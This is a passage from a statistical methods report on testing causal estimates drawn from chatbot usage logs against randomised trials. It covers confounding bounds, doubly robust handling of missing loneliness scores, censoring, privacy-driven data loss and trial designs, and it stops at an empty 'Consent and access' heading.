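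For each value of Γ, an analyst can calculate the range of average effects compatible with the log. De Bartolomeis and colleagues check whether the trial's effect falls inside that range. If the effect is clearly outside the range for Γ = 1.5, the confounding must be stronger than 1.5. The smallest Γ that the trial doesn't rule out is a lower bound on the confounding. Fawkes and colleagues proved that a trial can't provide an upper bound without extra assumptions, because it can always miss a narrow enough group of heavily confounded users.

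De Bartolomeis and colleagues also compare their lower bound with a critical value, here the smallest Γ at which the log's range of effects includes zero. They applied this test to heart disease in the Women's Health Initiative. When they included women who had already taken hormones for up to 20 years, the lower bound was 1.224, above the critical value of 1.164, so they rejected the observational result. When they excluded previous users, the bound fell to 1.009, just below the critical value of 1.017, so they no longer rejected it. A test for any confounding would have rejected both versions.

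These critical values are close to 1. A hidden trait that changed women's odds of taking hormones by less than 2% could have explained away the effect in the second analysis. Chatbots' effects on wellbeing are also small, so an analyst may find that similarly weak confounding is enough to explain them.

The lower bound on confounding strength can be far below the true value. If the hidden trait strongly affects who uses the chatbot but only weakly predicts how lonely they become, the bound stays near 1 however large the samples are. The method also compares averages, so it misses confounding that cancels out, and its result can reflect a failure of external validity rather than confounding.

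### People outside the trial and results after it ends

Even a strict equivalence test checks a log only for the kinds of people who could have joined the trial. Suppose that a tenth of a platform's users were eligible, and that the estimate from the log is exactly right for them but 0.2 SD too low for everyone else. The log and the trial will agree, but the company's estimate for all its users will be 0.18 SD too low. De Bartolomeis and colleagues warn in both their papers that the bias could be arbitrarily large outside the trial's population.

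Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among participants who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer (p = 0.021). The trial excluded anyone whose account was less than a month old, so the effect on those newer users may well be different. A smooth model like Fawkes and colleagues' could extend the trend to them, but the trial has no data on them to test whether the trend continues.

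Agreement at one date doesn't guarantee agreement later either. When Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, they found no significant effect on how competent or autonomous people felt. Two weeks later, both scores were 0.18 SD higher in the group that had given up AI for longer. An observational estimate of no effect on feelings of competence would have matched the trial's result at its end but not two weeks later. The change may be partly chance, since only 442 people answered the later survey and a result can become significant without the effect growing much. Even so, a short trial would miss any effect that takes months to develop.

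Confounding can also grow over time. If heavy users are more likely to be out of work, for instance, they may be no lonelier than light users after a month but much lonelier after a year. An estimate from the logs that passed the one-month comparison would then be wrong at one year.

### What a rejection leaves open

A rejection is stronger evidence than a pass, but it doesn't tell the company what to fix. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, split the gap between a valid trial and an observational study into two parts. Applied to conditional effects, the split is

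CATE(x, 0) − log's estimate at x = ( CATE(x, 0) − CATE(x, 1) ) + ( CATE(x, 1) − log's estimate at x )

The first bracket is a failure of external validity. The second is the log's bias, from confounding or from how people entered or left the data. The analyst can estimate only their sum, and the two can cancel. If they are plus seven and minus seven points, the log's estimate passes the test although both assumptions are false. With censored data, differences in how people left the two studies can also cause a gap.

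Demirel, Hussain and colleagues propose checking which people show the largest gap, since this may suggest what caused it. An unmeasured trait that influences who uses a chatbot heavily also makes heavy use harder to predict from the measured characteristics. So if the gap is largest among people whose use and loneliness are both hard to predict, confounding is a likely cause. If it is largest among people for whom only loneliness is hard to predict, the trial's volunteers probably differ from ordinary users in a way that affects their outcomes. If it is largest among people whose loneliness and inclusion in the analysis are both hard to predict, the likely cause is who was included.

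Researchers tried this on the Women's Health Initiative, where including long-time hormone users was already known to have distorted the observational result. The pattern pointed to that kind of selection, and most of the signal faded once they corrected for it. When they left the women's age and menopausal status out of the analysis, the signs of confounding grew stronger, as expected.

The method assumes that doctors' treatment decisions are fairly predictable once the relevant facts are known. Chatbot users don't follow a treatment protocol, and their use may be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to loneliness. The method also requires a trial large enough to show how the gap varies between kinds of people, and the main simulations used 50,000 trial participants. A company with a smaller trial may learn more by measuring a suspected confounder directly. For example, it could ask a sample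 of its users whether they live alone and check whether adjusting for the answer shrinks the gap.

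## Extending the test to wellbeing scores

Demirel and colleagues designed their test for durations, such as how long someone keeps using a chatbot. Unlike a censored duration, a missing loneliness score has no known lower limit, so the test must account for it differently.

The kernel part of the test works for both times and scores, so an analyst can extend the test to scores by replacing only ψ*, the substitute for a censored time in each person's signal. The replacement is a standard formula for missing data, but no published paper appears to have used it in the kernel test.

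### A substitute for a missing score

Let R = 1 if a person answers the questionnaire and R = 0 if not, and let H be her history, meaning everything recorded about her before the questionnaire, including X. Within one arm of one study, p(H) is the probability that someone with that history answers, and m(H) is the score that a model predicts for her. The substitute is

ψ^score = RY / p(H) − ( (R − p(H)) / p(H) ) × m(H)

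The first term weights the answers in the same way that IPCW weights recorded departures. For someone who doesn't answer, the second term equals m(H), so her substitute is her predicted score. For someone who does, the second term subtracts (1 − p)/p times her predicted score, because her weighted answer already represents (1 − p)/p people who didn't answer, and they would otherwise be counted twice.

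Seaman and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Introduction to Double Robust Methods for Incomplete Data*, give an equivalent form that is easier to read:

ψ^score = m(H) + R( Y − m(H) ) / p(H)

Everyone starts with a prediction, and the analyst then uses the respondents' prediction errors, suitably weighted, to correct it.

The formula assumes that scores are missing at random, R ⊥ Y | H, A, S, meaning that among people with the same history, arm and study, those who answer are no more or less lonely than those who don't. It also assumes that p(H) is above zero for every history that occurs. Under these assumptions, the substitute has the right average if either p or m is correct.

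Suppose a company asks 1,000 people in one arm to rate their loneliness from 1 to 4. The half who were already lonely at sign-up now average 3.0, and 40% of them answer. The other half average 2.0, and 80% of them answer. The true average is 2.5, but the company receives 200 answers averaging 3.0 and 400 averaging 2.0, for an average of 2.33. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate makes each group count as 500 people, which recovers 2.5.

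An analyst who ignores loneliness at sign-up would give everyone a 60% chance of answering and a predicted score of 2.33. The table shows the effect of this mistake in one model or both. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the lonelier half and the second is for the other half.

| Chance of answering | Predicted score | Average substitute in each half | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
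| 0.4, 0.8 (right) | 3.0, 2.0 (right) | 3.0, 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.4, 0.8 (right) | 2.33, 2.33 (wrong) | 3.0, 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.6, 0.6 (wrong) | 3.0, 2.0 (right) | 3.0, 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.6, 0.6 (wrong) | 2.33, 2.33 (wrong) | 2.78, 1.89 | 2.33 |

Seaman and Vansteelandt give the bias for people with a given history as a product of the two models' errors:

(assumed p − true p) × (predicted score − true average) / assumed p

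For the lonelier half in the last row, this is 0.2 × (−0.67) / 0.6 ≈ −0.22. The bias is zero if either error is zero. If both models are slightly wrong, the bias is usually small, but dividing by a small p can make it large. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated such a case and found that none of the doubly robust methods they tried beat simple prediction. They concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one". In reply, Robins and colleagues swapped the respondents and non-respondents in the same simulation, and prediction alone then did much worse than the doubly robust method.

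Prediction is risky when some kinds of people rarely answer. In one of Seaman and Vansteelandt's examples, people fall into three equal groups, and only about 2% of the third group respond. A straight line fitted to the respondents gave an overall average of 0.94, but the true average was 0.67. Weighting avoided this error, but in a version of the example where the straight line was correct, weighting had about eight times the variance of prediction. A chatbot company would face the same choice between prediction and weighting if users who had quit almost never answered its emails.

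### Putting the substitute into the test

The analyst puts ψ^score where ψ* stood in the censoring-doubly-robust (CDR) signal, and lets μ(X) be the average score predicted from X instead of the average stay. The kernel statistic and the bootstrap stay the same. For the signal to have the right average, she needs the right study-membership probabilities and, in each arm of each study, both of these:

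- the right response model, p, or the right score model, m; and
- the right treatment probabilities, or the right μ.

The first condition deals with the missing answers and the second with measured differences between heavy and light users. A trial meets the second automatically. If H contains nothing beyond X, then m and μ are the same model, and getting that model right satisfies both conditions.

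As with independent censoring, the conditional effects have to match between the studies, but the baselines can differ. By the same argument as for global censoring, the bias from missing answers cancels if people's later activity, scores and decisions to answer follow the same pattern in both studies, given X and treatment. The analyst still needs the right treatment and membership probabilities, and has to compute the signals the same way in both studies.

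*Inferring Comprehensive Cohort Causal Effects in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Xu, Nabi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this extension. It uses signals of the same kind to combine a trial of oral and topical ibuprofen for knee pain with a parallel study of patients who chose between the two. The trial had 273 patients and the parallel study 290, and 19.9% of all patients had no pain score at 12 months. On a 100-point scale, the estimated difference between the treatments was −0.13 points in the trial (95% confidence interval −6.18 to 5.92) and, assuming no hidden confounding, −0.02 in the parallel study (−5.79 to 5.75).

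These estimates are almost identical but imprecise. Under the rule for two one-sided tests, they show only that the two effects are within about 7 points of each other. The average pain scores behind the effects matched less well. When Xu and colleagues assumed that patients with the same measured characteristics would have the same pain scores in both studies, they had to suppose hidden confounding in the parallel study to reconcile the data. This kind of mismatch led Hussain and colleagues to compare effects instead of average outcomes. Xu and colleagues aim to estimate one overall effect and see how it changes with the amount of confounding they assume, rather than to test for agreement at every x.

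Other recent methods combine trials with observational data to correct the observational data rather than test it. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Analysis of High-dimensional RCT and RWD Subject to Censoring*, joined a trial of lung-cancer surgery to registry records with censored survival times. They assumed external validity, meaning that the effect is the same in both sources for patients with the same characteristics. They attributed any remaining gap to hidden confounding, which they found in the registry, estimated and removed. This can make the combined estimate more precise, but an analyst who assumes external validity to make the correction can't use the same comparison to test that assumption.

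### Why later activity belongs in H but not in X

If answering depended only on X, the arm and the study, the test wouldn't need weights. The analyst could fit all her models to the respondents, because respondents with the same X would be representative of everyone with that X. *When Listwise Deletion Works* (2026) makes the general point that respondents can give the right effects within a group even when they give the wrong overall average. In the example above, the respondents in each half have the right average, but the two halves are mixed in the wrong proportions.

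Weights become necessary when people stop answering because of something that happened after the start. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to heavy chatbot use and 1,000 to light use, and everyone has the same X. By the second week, 600 of the heavy users and 200 of the light users have begun chatting late at night. In both arms, late-night users end the month at 3.0 and the others at 2.0. Only 40% of the late-night users answer, compared with 80% of the others. The heavy users average 2.6 and the light users 2.2, so heavy use adds 0.4 points.

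Among respondents the averages are 2.43 and 2.11, a difference of only 0.32. Adjusting for X doesn't change these averages because everyone has the same X. If the analyst includes late-night use in H, the weights recover 2.6 and 2.2.

But if she also includes late-night use in X, the effect disappears. She would be comparing late-night heavy users with late-night light users, who both average 3.0, and the other heavy users with the other light users, who both average 2.0. In this example, heavy use makes people lonelier only by keeping them up at night, and she has held that constant. Adjusting for late-night use also undoes the randomisation, as adjusting for time spent did in Fang and colleagues' trial.

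X can therefore contain only what was fixed before treatment began, which is how *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* defines it. X must also be the same in both studies, because the test compares their effects at each value of X. H can contain anything recorded before the questionnaire, and it can differ between the studies as long as it explains the missing answers in each. For example, a trial might ask about mood every week while the log records only activity.

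Medical researchers already use later information in this way. Seaman and Vansteelandt describe an HIV trial in which 16% of patients dropped out, and those who had stopped their assigned therapy were more likely to do so. The analysts modelled dropout using whether each patient was still on therapy at the previous visit, but compared the arms as randomised. In a chatbot trial, the equivalent information is whether someone has stopped using the chatbot.

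This is necessary even when response rates are equal. *When Listwise Deletion Works* reanalyses an experiment in which 61.3% of the placebo arm and 62.1% of the treatment arm answered the follow-up survey. When the analysis allowed the treatment's effect on response to vary with education and other characteristics, it found clear evidence that response depended on treatment (p = 0.005).

### Repeated surveys

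When a study surveys people several times, a person gives a final score only if they stay through every round, so the chance of getting that score is the product of their chances of staying at each round. If p₁ is the chance of answering the first survey and p₂ the chance of answering the second after answering the first, a person who answers both gets a weight of 1/(p₁p₂). *The Appalachia Mind Health Initiative (AMHI)*, the protocol for a trial of internet-based therapy for depression, plans to use such weights for eight survey dates over a year. A person with a 90% chance of continuing at each date would have a final weight of 2.3. The weight would be 17 at 70% and 256 at 50%.

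With two surveys, the substitute becomes

ψ^score = m₁ + (R₁/p₁) × (m₂ − m₁) + (R₁R₂/(p₁p₂)) × (Y − m₂)

Here m₁ is the final score predicted from what the analyst knows at the start, and m₂ is the prediction updated with the first survey. Suppose a woman's predicted score is 2.0 at the start. She has an 80% chance of answering the first survey, and her answers raise the prediction to 3.0. If she then drops out, the value substituted for her final score is 2.0 + 1.0/0.8 = 3.25. A method that used only people with final scores would discard her answers, even though they show she was becoming lonelier before she left.

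*Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) explains how to fit these models. The analyst first fits a model to people who completed both surveys, predicting their final scores from everything known by the time of the first survey, and applies it to everyone who answered that survey. She then fits a second model to the resulting predictions, using only the starting information, and applies it to everyone. At each step she weights people by their chance of having stayed.

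This method needs either all the response models or all the score models to be right. *Sequential Double Robustness in Right-Censored Longitudinal Models* (2017) develops estimators that need only one of the two to be right at each date. An analyst could therefore rely on them if her model of who answers the first survey and her model of scores after it were good, even if her other two models were wrong.

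The formula also assumes that nobody comes back after missing a survey. *Using observational study data as an external control group* describes a simple way to ensure this by treating people as having dropped out at their first missed visit. This can discard a lot of data. In Folk and Dunn's four-round survey, it would remove the third- and fourth-round answers of anyone who skipped only the second round.

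### If the silent people differ

No analysis of the collected answers can show whether scores are missing at random. An analyst can instead calculate how wrong that assumption would have to be to change her conclusion, which *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* calls a tipping-point analysis. In the late-night example, 44% of the heavy users and 28% of the light users don't answer. If the heavy users who didn't answer were 0.91 points less lonely than predicted, and the light users who didn't answer matched their predictions, the effect of 0.4 points would disappear. If the predictions were wrong by the same amount in both arms, they would have to be off by 2.5 points to remove the effect, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 4.

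The analyst can vary these errors separately in the trial and the log to see when the test's result changes. *Sensitivity analysis for calibrated inverse probability-of-censoring weighted estimators under non-ignorable dropout* takes a related approach. It lets the chance of answering depend directly on the unseen score and varies the strength of that dependence. Neither approach gives the true size of the error, and the company would have to reach some of the people who didn't answer to learn it. *Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data* develops methods for following up a subsample of them.

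### Use that changes from day to day

The test compares two treatments that each begin on a particular date. Daily minutes of chatbot use don't fit this design, because people decide every day how long to chat, partly in response to how they feel. A bad Tuesday may lead to a long conversation on Wednesday, which may affect how the person feels on Thursday. Mood is then both a result of earlier use and a cause of later use. Adjusting for mood in an ordinary regression removes part of the effect of earlier use, but leaving it out confounds the effect of later use.

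One solution is to give people more weight at each date the less likely they were, given their history up to then, to use the chatbot as much as they did. *Effect of elevated depressive symptoms during adolescence on health-related quality of life* did this for an exposure measured in three waves, with separate weights to account for people lost to follow-up. Suppose a chatbot user has a 70% chance of heavy use each week and an 80% chance of answering each weekly survey. The probability that she is a heavy user for four weeks and answers every survey is 0.7⁴ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.10, so if she does, she counts as about ten people. The method requires the company to have measured, every week, whatever affects both her use and her loneliness.

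The result is an estimate of how one strategy compares with another, such as using a chatbot for an hour a day for four weeks rather than ten minutes a day. A trial can check it only if the researchers randomly assigned people to those strategies. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, but participants chose how many minutes to spend. Zhao and colleagues randomised how long people gave up AI. Their trial could check an estimate from logs that compared people who stopped for two weeks with people who stopped for one day. It can't show what happens when someone goes from 30 minutes a day to 60, because most of the harm or benefit might come from the first 30.

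Even a trial of daily limits would need care, because some people would ignore their limit. Xu and colleagues point out that when trial participants don't comply, "treatment" in the trial means what the researchers assigned, while in the observational study it means what people did. Some people in Zhao and colleagues' 14-day group used AI despite being assigned to stop, but the logs contain no one like that.

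The engaging voice increased average use compared with text, but the voice trial is a doubtful source for the effect of each extra minute on loneliness. Dividing the effect of voice on loneliness by the increase in minutes treats voice as an instrument, something random that affects loneliness only by changing minutes. This assumption is hard to believe because the sound of a voice may itself comfort people. A randomly assigned daily limit would be a better instrument. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* extends its test to instruments, but the effects then apply only to people whose behaviour the assignment changes.

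Most methods for censored data do not cover treatments that change over time. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared 53 ways of estimating conditional effects on survival times, all for a single treatment with two options, and excluded treatments that vary over time. Doubly robust estimators exist for time-varying treatments, and an analyst could use them to build a signal for each strategy. She would still need to compare the strategies among people with the same X at the start, and few people in a log may have followed either strategy for the whole month.

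## Which assumptions hold in chatbot logs

Chatbot companies already hold most of the data that the censoring-aware test needs, but no published study appears to have run the test on usage data from any AI system. Existing chatbot studies suggest that several of the test's assumptions would fail on such data.

### The same treatment

A trial can test an estimate from logs only if both compare the same two treatments. OpenAI's logs and the trial it ran with MIT both contain voice and text conversations, but "voice" meant something different in each. Phang and colleagues report that the trial used two voices, one instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and the other "formal, composed, and efficient". The researchers also chose at random which of two speakers each participant heard. Ordinary users talked to a voice that had neither set of instructions, and they could pick the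 speaker themselves. If the trial and the logs disagreed about the effect of voice, these differences could be the reason.

The log must also include people who had the treatment and people who didn't during the same period, which rules out many A/B tests. When a company tests a new model and then gives it to everyone, nobody in the log has chosen between the old model and the new one. Comparing users before and after the launch would confuse the model's effect with the effects of everything else that changed. The test suits features that people can turn on or off, such as memory, and choices such as voice or text.

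Model updates can change a treatment while the log is being collected. Suppose a memory feature adds 5 days to the average stay with one version of a model and 2 days with the next. The randomised trial finishes before the update, but half the people in the log start after it. The trial's estimate is 5 days and the log's is 3.5. Each is correct for the versions it covers, but with enough data, a statistical test will still reject the hypothesis that they agree.

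A company can avoid this by taking the log from the same weeks as the trial and ending everyone's follow-up on the day of the update. That cutoff causes only administrative censoring, which is harmless once the analyst accounts for sign-up dates, but it shortens follow-up.

Many people also use more than one chatbot. In Fang and colleagues' trial, about 35% of participants already used assistants other than ChatGPT more than a few times a week. Suppose heavy chatbot use raises loneliness scores by five points, and a quarter of the people listed as light users in one company's log are heavy users of a rival chatbot. The difference between heavy and light users would then be 3.75 points in the log, but five points in a trial that limited people's use of every chatbot.

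Researchers can't easily see this other use. Zhao and colleagues could check for forbidden messages only on ChatGPT and relied on participants' own reports for other assistants. A panel that follows people across services can record more of it. Iannelli (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, used a commercial panel whose members agreed to let it record their browsing, Google searches and use of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude.

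### The same outcome

The trial and the log can use the same retention outcome if the analyst applies one inactivity threshold to both, but the log usually has no wellbeing outcome. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness with a standard eight-item questionnaire. None of the 11 questions in OpenAI's pop-up survey asked how lonely people were. The closest asked whether using ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with others, which requires users to estimate the very effect the researchers are trying to measure.

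Researchers can measure an outcome differently in chatbot logs and in a trial even when they give it the same name. Phang and colleagues used classifiers to detect emotional cues in both. They classified each platform conversation as a whole, but in the trial they classified one message at a time and counted the conversation if any message qualified. To compare the two sources, an analyst would have to rerun the classifiers on one of them using the other's method.

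Self-reports and logs can also differ. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, people who had given up AI for 14 days reported spending less time on it than the one-day group did, by 0.43 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, time spent did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.80). Participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But the records covered only ChatGPT and the estimates from them were imprecise, so the reports may have been accurate. A company that compared self-reports from a trial with its own records could reject a sound estimate because of such a mismatch.

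### Shared characteristics and overlap

The test can use only the characteristics that both studies measured. OpenAI's logs lacked users' gender and earlier experience with AI, but Fang and colleagues asked about both in their trial. Participants who had used companion chatbots before were more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT at the end of the trial, and women socialised less than men. These exploratory analyses suggest that the missing characteristics matter.

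Fang and colleagues' participants used accounts that the researchers had created for the study, so they had no account age or past activity to compare with the extensive records of ordinary users in OpenAI's logs. An analyst who paired the two would have very little to put in X. Zhao and colleagues let people keep their own accounts, which makes their trial easier to match.

Companies can infer some missing characteristics. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of consumer users by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified first names as typically masculine or feminine. According to Search Engine World's *New Study out*, the share of users with typically feminine names rose from about 37% in January 2024 to about 52% in July 2025. An analyst who uses such guesses for the log should apply the same classifier to the trial's participants, even if they stated their gender. Otherwise X would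 mean different things in the two studies.

Each kind of person must also have some chance of being in either study. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, invited 1,250 who met their criteria and enrolled 625. They required Chrome to be a person's main browser, which probably excluded many people who use ChatGPT mostly on a phone. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, Chatterji and colleagues' sample of chatbot logs covered only logged-in adults on consumer plans, so it provides no evidence about people who use ChatGPT through an employer or without an account.

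Trial participants and users in the logs can have similar recorded characteristics but different experience with the chatbot. Nearly 70% of the participants in Fang and colleagues' trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, while voice users in the logs include people who tried it, liked it and kept using it. An analyst could match the two groups on earlier voice use, but would then keep fewer than a third of the trial's participants.

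### Effects on other people

Writing a person's outcome as Y(a) assumes that it depends only on her own treatment. When one person's treatment affects another's outcome, statisticians call it interference. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 7.7% of the written answers from the 14-day group described turning to other people for help or company that the participant would otherwise have sought from AI. Those friends and colleagues presumably had more company as a result.

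Suppose giving up AI makes a person three points less lonely and also makes one of her colleagues one point less lonely. If all these colleagues are in the control group, the trial's estimate will be only two points. Zhao and colleagues recruited individuals online from across the United States, so probably few of them knew each other. This spillover is a bigger problem in an A/B test that splits the staff of one company or the pupils of one school, and the test's designers may need to assign whole workplaces or schools instead.

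Friends may start using a chatbot around the same time, and each may then have less time for the other. An estimate from the logs would include some of this shared effect, but a trial on people who don't know each other would not, so the two could disagree even without confounding. Interference can also happen through the product, for example if a company trains its model on ratings from one arm of a test and then serves that model to both arms.

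### Records that disappear

A user who deletes her account has an unusually clear departure date, but if the company also erases all her records, she disappears from the data. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, and half leave on day 10 and half on day 30, so the average stay is 20 days. If 200 of the early leavers delete their accounts and their records are erased, the log shows 300 people who left on day 10 and 500 who left on day 30, an average of 22.5 days. Weighting can't correct this because the log no longer shows that the 200 signed up. The company could keep an anonymous count of deletions by sign-up date, treatment and length of stay, if its privacy rules allow it.

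Shared accounts also make the average stay look longer. If a couple share an account and one of them leaves on day 10 and the other on day 30, the log contains one user who stayed for 30 days. Logged-out use has the opposite effect, because one person can look like several users who each stayed briefly. According to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, OpenAI acknowledges that it counts some logged-out people more than once because they use several devices.

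Whether a privacy system biases an estimate depends more on how it breaks the link between a user's records than on how many links it breaks. Suppose one company replaces every user's identifier 30 days after she signs up. It loses track of everybody, but on a date unrelated to when they would have left, so outcomes within 30 days are unaffected. Suppose another company loses track of only 5% of its users, all of whom opt out of data sharing because they are about to quit. Its estimate may be biased. Deleting old logs on a fixed schedule also leaves outcomes within the window unaffected, but it erases the past behaviour that an analyst would want in X.

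Some privacy measures make it impossible to group conversations by user. Analysts can't run the kernel test on such data, because the test needs a signal for each person. This was the case for the anonymised conversations that Phang and colleagues used to compare voice with text. For their study of heavy users, they kept an internal identifier but didn't use it to connect the classifier or survey results to any other account information. Only about 400 people had both survey answers and enough English conversations to classify.

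A company doesn't need to keep detailed records on everyone, because the trial's size limits the precision of the comparison. If the people in both studies vary equally, a log ten times the size of the trial makes the comparison's standard error only about 5% larger than an unlimited log would. For a trial of 1,000 people, the company could ask a random sample of users for permission to keep their records linked, and stop once 10,000 had agreed.

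### Why payment makes global censoring doubtful

Global censoring, in which people drop out in the same way in the trial and the log, is hard to believe when researchers pay the trial's participants. A participant who loses interest in the chatbot still has a reason to answer the last survey if she will be paid for it, whereas an ordinary user who loses interest has no reason to stay in touch with the company.

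In the version of the memory-feature example where the company loses track of more of the users who are about to leave, its log gives an effect of 6.25 days instead of 5. Suppose researchers run a trial of the same feature and pay participants to keep their accounts linked to the study, whether or not they use the chatbot. The researchers lose track of only 10% of the people still there on day 20, at random, and correctly estimate an effect of 5 days.

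The two estimates differ by 1.25 days, so with enough data the test will reject. The log's estimate is wrong, but a company that blamed confounding would be looking for a problem that doesn't exist. The difference in losses could also hide real confounding. If confounding lowered the log's estimate by 1.25 days, the two estimates would match and the test would not reject.

Trials also lose people in ways that logs don't. In their trial, Fang and colleagues excluded people who skipped the chatbot for four days, but such users stay in a company's log.

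Even with global censoring, the test would need similar people to have the same distribution of leaving times in both studies, and evidence from mental-health apps suggests that they wouldn't. Baumel, Edan and Kane's *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement with unguided e-mental health* compared how people used the same self-help programmes in trials and in ordinary life. People were more than four times as likely to use them in trials, according to The Mental Elf's *Engagement with digital mental health interventions remains poorly understood*. These programmes weren't chatbots like ChatGPT, but Baumel and colleagues suggest that active recruitment, human contact and repeated assessments may change how people behave in trials, and chatbot trials often have at least two of these.

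Paying participants to use the chatbot causes a further problem. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required five, and Phang and colleagues observe that most people mainly aimed to meet the minimum. Anyone who stopped using the chatbot for long also left the analysis, so quitting the chatbot and quitting the study were nearly the same event. A trial like this can't measure how long people would use a chatbot if nobody paid them. Researchers could instead stop paying people for use and see who continues, as the researchers in a study of texting with strangers did.

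### Why an A/B test is a better match for the logs

Global censoring is more plausible when a platform's A/B test is compared with its own logs. Nobody in either group is paid, and the same login system, opt-out button and deletion policy apply to both. If the company draws the test's users at random from all its users and takes the log from the same weeks, users in both groups should also leave at similar times under the same treatment, apart from any effect of being free to choose that treatment.

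The assumption that censoring is the same in the log and the A/B test can still fail because people in the log chose their treatment. Suppose people who worry about privacy avoid the memory feature and also tend to opt out of data sharing. In the A/B test, they are split evenly between the two arms. In the log, most of them are in the group without the feature, so that group loses more members than the control arm does. If worrying about privacy is unrelated to how long people stay, censoring is still independent within each study and the weights can correct for the difference. If worried users also tend to leave sooner, neither censoring assumption holds.

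The company can check whether choosers differ from non-choosers by comparing them on an outcome that the feature can't affect. Demirel and colleagues give the example of a Covid vaccine, which shouldn't protect anyone in the first few days after the injection. If vaccinated people have fewer infections in those days, they must differ from the unvaccinated in some other way. A memory feature that starts working in the second conversation can't affect how long the first one lasts. If people who turned the feature on had longer first conversations than similar people who didn't, the analyst hasn't measured every difference between the two groups.

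### When activity data might be enough

Payment is not a problem if censoring is independent within each study, because the trial and the log can then lose different numbers of people for different reasons. This assumption may be plausible in logs, because a company can see how often each person visits, how long she stays and whether her use has been falling. For example, if the chance of disappearing from view among people whose use has halved in the past week doesn't depend on how soon they would have left, the analyst can weight those who remain to account for those who disappeared.

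This is probably the best argument for using the test with a recruited trial. It's strongest for retention, since falling use is often the first stage of leaving. It's weaker for loneliness, because someone who stops answering surveys because she has become lonely may use the chatbot at least as much as before.

The activity data also have to be detailed enough. Iannelli studied whether getting an answer from an AI assistant leads people to search Google more in the next half hour. People often ask an assistant in the middle of a busy spell, such as planning a trip, when they would have searched more anyway. To measure this, the researchers picked moments when the same people were equally busy but got no AI answer. Searches rose after these moments too, by 76% as much as after real answers.

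Comparing people with others who had been similarly active over the previous 30 days didn't help, because the moments without an answer still reproduced 75% of the apparent effect. Matching on activity in the past half hour instead reduced the apparent effect from 2.87 extra searches an hour to 0.79, and the moments without an answer reproduced only 7% of it (95% interval −34% to 34%).

A similar problem could arise when researchers lose track of users over several weeks, although this isn't the same as timing a question to an assistant. A user's daily activity may show a bad week that makes her both opt out of data sharing and quit, while her monthly total may not. The analyst would have to use daily activity only to model the losses and keep it out of X, as with wellbeing scores. This would mean extending the published version of the censoring-doubly-robust signal, which models losses from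 X alone.

She also couldn't be sure she had enough detail. Iannelli simulated data in which the true effect was zero and the timing of events depended strongly on details that the matching ignored. The matching still found an effect. A check with a realistic number of inserted moments couldn't distinguish this case from one in which the matching worked. An analyst who finds no sign of outcome-dependent censoring in a log may likewise have too little data to detect it.

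### Letting chance decide who gets to choose

A different design removes several of these problems. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, randomly split 445 students into two groups. They randomly assigned the 235 students in one group to a short lesson in either mathematics or vocabulary, and let the other 210 choose. The lessons and the test were the same for both groups. Because the split was random, the two groups differed only by chance at the start.

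Among students assigned at random, the mathematics lesson raised mathematics scores by 4.01 points. Among those who chose their lesson, the difference was 5.01 points, an overestimate of 25%. For vocabulary, the figures were 8.25 and 9.00. The researchers had measured 25 characteristics that might explain the students' choices. Adjusting for these with ordinary regression removed 84% of the bias for mathematics and 94% for vocabulary. Adjusting only for sex, age, marital status and ethnicity, with a standard matching method, removed 17% and 30%.

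These percentages are rough, because the original gaps were only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors and could partly have been due to chance. The contrast between the two sets of characteristics is still useful to a chatbot company. The best single predictor of which lesson students chose was whether they preferred literature to mathematics. A company could ask people similar questions about a companion character, such as whether they would like one, why, and how lonely they are, before it decides who gets one and who can choose.

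With this design, the company knows everyone's chance of being in each group, so it can't get those probabilities wrong. The design also ensures that the two groups overlap in the kinds of people they include. External validity holds too, unless being allowed to choose changes how people respond to what they get. If the estimates disagree, the likely causes are confounding among the people who chose, differences in dropout, or an effect of being allowed to choose.

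Dropout would be a much bigger problem for a chatbot company than it was for Shadish and colleagues. They lost five of the 450 students who signed up, because each lesson lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately. In a field study they discuss, nearly two thirds of people refused to take part after the researchers assigned them to a group. Over a month of chatbot use, people who didn't get the version they wanted might leave sooner than people who chose theirs. The analyst would still need the weights, and global censoring would be plausible but not guaranteed.

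A company comes close to this design whenever it picks users at random for an A/B test of a feature and lets everyone else choose whether to use it. The table compares this design with the other two ways to pair a trial with observational data.

| Pairing | Is global censoring plausible? | Outcomes it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited trial and a platform's logs | Doubtful, because only the trial's participants are paid to stay in touch | Wellbeing, if the company also surveys people in the log, including those who quit; retention only if nobody is paid to use the chatbot | Few shared characteristics, and volunteers may respond differently |
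| Platform A/B test and the same platform's logs | Yes, if both cover the same weeks and follow the same data rules | Retention, time spent and other behaviour that the log records | No wellbeing scores without a survey, and only features that some people choose |
| Users randomised to be assigned a feature or to choose it | Yes, unless getting to choose affects who drops out | Retention and wellbeing, if payment doesn't depend on use | Covers only people who agree to take part |

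### Consent and access

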